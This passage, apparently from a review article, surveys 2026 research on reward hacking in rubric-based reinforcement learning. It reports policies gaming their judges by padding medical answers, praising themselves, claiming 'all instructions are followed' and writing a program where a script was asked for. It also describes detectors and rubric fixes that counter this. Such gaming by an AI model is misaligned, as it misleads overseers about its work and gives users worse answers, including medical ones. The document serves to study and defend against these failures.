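In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two failures separately. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, they trained once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Three judges that were not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the responses on the same criteria.

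On the untrained model's responses, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both subjects. Wrongful passes matter most here because a policy can learn to write responses that get them. They made up 10% of GPT-4o-mini's medical verdicts and 20% of its science verdicts, compared with about 5% for GPT-OSS-120B.

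Every 25 steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training verifier had begun to credit since the last check:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

With the weak verifier, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Under the weak verifier, the rate rose about as much for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters as for the one with 7 billion.

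Real improvements become rarer as training goes on, which could raise the rate even if the number of wrongful passes stayed the same. But the rewards also diverged in the medical run with the weak verifier. GPT-4o-mini's reward rose almost to the end, while the panel's rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36. The policy therefore learned a good deal from a weak verifier before exploitation outweighed further improvement.

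Scores on HealthBench followed the same pattern:

| Training verifier | Before training | Best score | Step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.4 | 29.3 (step 200) | 27.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.4 | 31.9 (step 350) | 31.6 |

By step 450, the policy with the weak verifier had lost about a fifth of its gain. (The paper's text puts the loss at 25%, but its scores give 19%.)

The panel's members matched human experts' verdicts only about as well as GPT-OSS-120B did, so some of the strong verifier's apparent mistakes may be the panel's. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids this problem by using tasks for which a program can calculate the true reward of every rollout. In all replications, training against a lenient verifier led to a lower true reward than training on the true reward itself, and the difference was statistically significant in most of them.

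### What the verifiers overlooked

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort the 53,447 wrongful passes from all four runs into three groups, shown here with examples from the chart request:

- **Partly met criteria (36%).** The criterion requires the largest value and its year, and the response gives only the value.
- **Unstated content (35%).** The response mentions a peak in 2022, and the verifier infers the figure.
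- **Loose matches (29%).** The criterion requires a fall of more than half in 2020, and the response mentions only that loans changed that year.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both verifiers and barely changed during training. Splitting compound criteria might therefore help with either verifier, although some criteria, such as one about the notes of a chord, make sense only as a whole.

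### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Grading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs only the policy and the rubrics, which they call the self-internalization gap:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's system prompt and sample ten responses to each of 300 prompts.
2. Calculate each response's average log-probability per token under the same policy, once with the rubric in the prompt and once without it.
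3. Subtract the value with the rubric from the value without it, and average the results.

If a response averages −0.5 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, its gap is −0.4. The gap moves toward zero as the policy learns to write what it would write if it could see the rubric. This is a high standard, because when the untrained model could see the medical rubrics, the panel scored it 0.75, about twice the best score the weak-verifier run reached without them.

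In each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97 and was closest to zero within 100 steps of that reward's peak. With the weak verifier, the gap stalled or reversed midway through training, but the training reward gave no reason to stop.

The practical benefit was small, however. In medical runs with the weak verifier and policies of three sizes, stopping when the gap was closest to zero would have lost at most 0.13 points of panel reward out of 100. Stopping when the training reward peaked would have lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points.

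The gap also can't be used to detect a bad rubric. It measures how closely the policy's ordinary responses resemble those it writes to satisfy the rubric, so it can keep improving even if those responses are bloated. In the medical run with the strong verifier, it improved until the end, although judges without the rubric rated the answers as worse after training.

### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

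For that run, the panel compared the trained model's responses with the original model's on 500 prompts. When the judges had the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. These are their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
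| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This probably happened because the rubrics rewarded adding material much more than avoiding errors. Criteria for things a response should contain, such as a particular fact or a disclaimer, held 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about errors and things to avoid held 8.6%. After training, responses met 42.5% of the first group, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the second, down from 51.6%. They also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Mahmoud and colleagues note that these are correlations, and they didn't train a policy on more balanced rubrics.

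The judges without a rubric weren't neutral either, because their instructions listed conciseness among the qualities to rate and told them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate response. The trained model also did better than the original on HealthBench. No physicians compared the two models' responses, so it is uncertain which model is better overall, but a loss of factual correctness is hard to dismiss as a stylistic preference.

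### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which of a judge's weaknesses the policy has found, or when. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created a test environment, CHERRL, in which they plant the weakness themselves. The reward is

reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

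where the clean score comes from a judge with a rubric, and the bonus is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the response and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, blessing phrases, praise for the response itself, and a set structure. The team trained Qwen3-4B with each of them on VerInstruct, the instruction-following data from VerIF, and on HealthBench.

The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. It never found the blessing phrases on VerInstruct or the set structure on HealthBench. The team dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which both the average bonus and the share of top-scoring responses with the feature passed their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result.

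| Data | Rewarded feature | Exploitation began | Odds ratio | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | Step 68 | 1.02 | Step 75 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | Step 91 | 0.91 | Step 86 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | Step 116 | 1.09 | Step 132 |
| VerInstruct | Set structure | Step 301 | 0.86 | Step 383 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 | Step 454 |
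| VerInstruct | Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 | Step 482 |

The odds ratio is the odds of finding the feature in a successful response divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one, measured over the first 60 steps. Features with a low ratio took longest to emerge. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature often accompanies good responses, training reinforces both. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but a short trial run might show which features a policy is likely to learn first.

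Self-praise took the longest to appear but harmed performance the most. On IFBench, the model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a planted bias, and 23.7 after learning to praise itself. On HealthBench, the corresponding scores were 42.8, 47.4 and 36.1. Tests that rely on a judge can fail to detect this problem or even give the self-praising model a higher score. On Arena-Hard, where a judge compares responses, the self-praising model trained on VerInstruct scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without the bias.

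### Finding exploitation in training logs

Wang and colleagues also built a detector, the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA). It reads the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the clean scores or the planted feature. It compares early responses with late ones to guess the shortcut, counts how often the shortcut appears, and then searches for the step at which it began to spread.

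The better of two versions detected exploitation in all six runs and estimated the starting step with an average error of 20 steps, at about five cents per run. The coding agent Claude Code, run with four different models, also detected all six, with average errors of 33 to 70 steps. Two simpler monitors, which judged fixed samples from one step at a time, each missed three of the six. A friendly closing line looks harmless in a single response, and only comparing responses over time shows that the model has started adding one habitually.

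These results don't yet show that RHDA could stop a bad run in time, because it worked from completed logs. All six runs contained exploitation, so the results don't show how often RHDA would raise a false alarm. RHDA sometimes found roughly the right step but named the wrong shortcut. For example, it described the blessing phrases on HealthBench as padding with commentary. Real judges may also have several weaker biases at once, which would be harder to separate.

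### Closing the loopholes

In RIFL, He and colleagues found that policies added claims such as "all instructions are followed" to persuade the verifier. They therefore added two criteria to every rubric, requiring that the response be free of odd artifacts such as long self-evaluations and that its last sentence not be cut off. Since RIFL uses an all-or-nothing reward, a response that fails either criterion gets no reward.

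One test prompt asked for number jokes for a kindergarten class. Without the added criteria, the policy followed each joke with a note on the requirements it met, then revised and repeated the whole set. With the criteria, it wrote five jokes and nothing else. He and colleagues report that the criteria solved the problem, but they give examples rather than rates.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that a stronger verifier reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science, on a scale from 1 to 7. Quality still fell because the stronger verifier applied the same incomplete rubrics.

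*CARE* (Li, Song et al., 2026) revises the criteria during training. For each prompt, GPT-4.1 writes a reference response in advance. At each step, a judge compares the highest-scoring rollout with the reference. If the rollout has exploited a criterion, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a rule against the trick, and any response that breaks such a rule earns zero. Otherwise, the judge turns the most important difference between the two responses into a sharper criterion.

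In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, and the rubric required only "a script". The policy wrote a Python program. CARE added a rule that the response must be a broadcast script, not a program.

The team trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 9,000 prompts and tracked how often its responses beat GPT-4.1's. With a fixed rubric, this win rate peaked around step 100 and then fell. Two general criteria against hacking delayed the decline until about step 220. With CARE, the rate was still rising at step 300, when it reached 47%. These are the scores on two tests of instruction following:

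| Training | InFoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating GPT-4.1's responses | 82.2 | 61.7 |
| Fixed rubric | 81.2 | 62.8 |
| Fixed rubric and two general criteria | 82.0 | 64.9 |
| Repairs only, no reference response | 77.4 | 59.3 |
| Repairs only, broken rules just lower the average | 80.8 | 63.4 |
| Repairs only | 82.9 | 64.4 |
| Full method | 83.9 | 68.5 |

Repairing the rubric without a reference response worked worse than leaving it unchanged. Without a reference, the judge often misidentified exploitation, and human reviewers agreed with 67.1% of its decisions, compared with 99.1% when it had one. The method therefore depends on a stronger model that can already do the task well, and part of its gain may come from that model's knowledge.

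*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes DR Tulu, a system that keeps adding negative rules as new exploits appear. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in rubrics before training starts.

A cheaper remedy leaves the criteria alone but changes which ones count. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, randomly ignore 30% to 50% of a rubric's criteria at each step, using the same selection for every rollout of a prompt. A trick that satisfies one criterion then pays off only some of the time. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade responses to separate tests:

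| Training | Medicine, best score | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the ordinary run's best score was ten points higher than the late average with half the criteria dropped, so stopping the ordinary run at that point would have worked better. But a trainer needs a trustworthy outside judge to find that point, while dropping criteria requires no extra judging.

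Yang and colleagues also tested POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria that some rollouts meet and others fail. It averaged 27.0 in medicine over the same late steps, 1.2 points below ordinary training. They suggest that POW3R puts the most pressure on the criteria that the policy is learning to game. With one run for each method, the gap is weak evidence, but it is a reason to check POW3R's gains with an independent judge.

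### Many criteria or one overall score

Surface appeal is less likely to sway a judge that checks specific criteria than one that gives an overall impression. For instance, RLCF's judge rejected the jumbled translation only when it had a checklist. Judging each criterion separately also lets developers see which one is failing, so they can fix it or have a program check it instead of the judge.

When a reward sums several criteria, a policy can score well on the easy ones while neglecting the one that matters. Similarly, the policy in NVIDIA's mathematics runs improved on the easy length reward at the expense of correctness. Rufus-Air's team left out optional criteria because the policy padded its responses to meet them.

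*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this by training Qwen3-4B on medical prompts with the same criteria, changing only how they are turned into a reward. It measures coverage by scoring responses on HealthBench's criteria for each prompt, and appropriateness by scoring them on a separate set of physician-written criteria, such as whether the response clearly tells someone to seek emergency care.

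| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Groups in which every criterion must hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

The weighted sum did worst, and shortening the responses barely helped. A test on the untrained model's answers suggests why. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. When criteria had to be met in groups, naming an item no longer raised the score.

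The judge that gave the overall score in this experiment still read every criterion, so the result isn't evidence against using a rubric. In Gunjal and colleagues' medical runs, an overall score led to much better results with a rubric than without one. For medical advice, the best-supported choice is therefore to write specific criteria but reward each response with a single overall score.

That advice may not carry over to other tasks. In science, the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 11.2 points, and neither grouping the original criteria nor scoring them as a whole recovered more than 3.2 of those points. In writing, the weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16.0 points. Even in medicine, appropriateness ended well below its starting level under every reward in the table. The runs also lasted only 300 steps, and in CHERRL the policy didn't start exploiting self-praise until after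 step 450, so longer training might expose weaknesses in overall scores.
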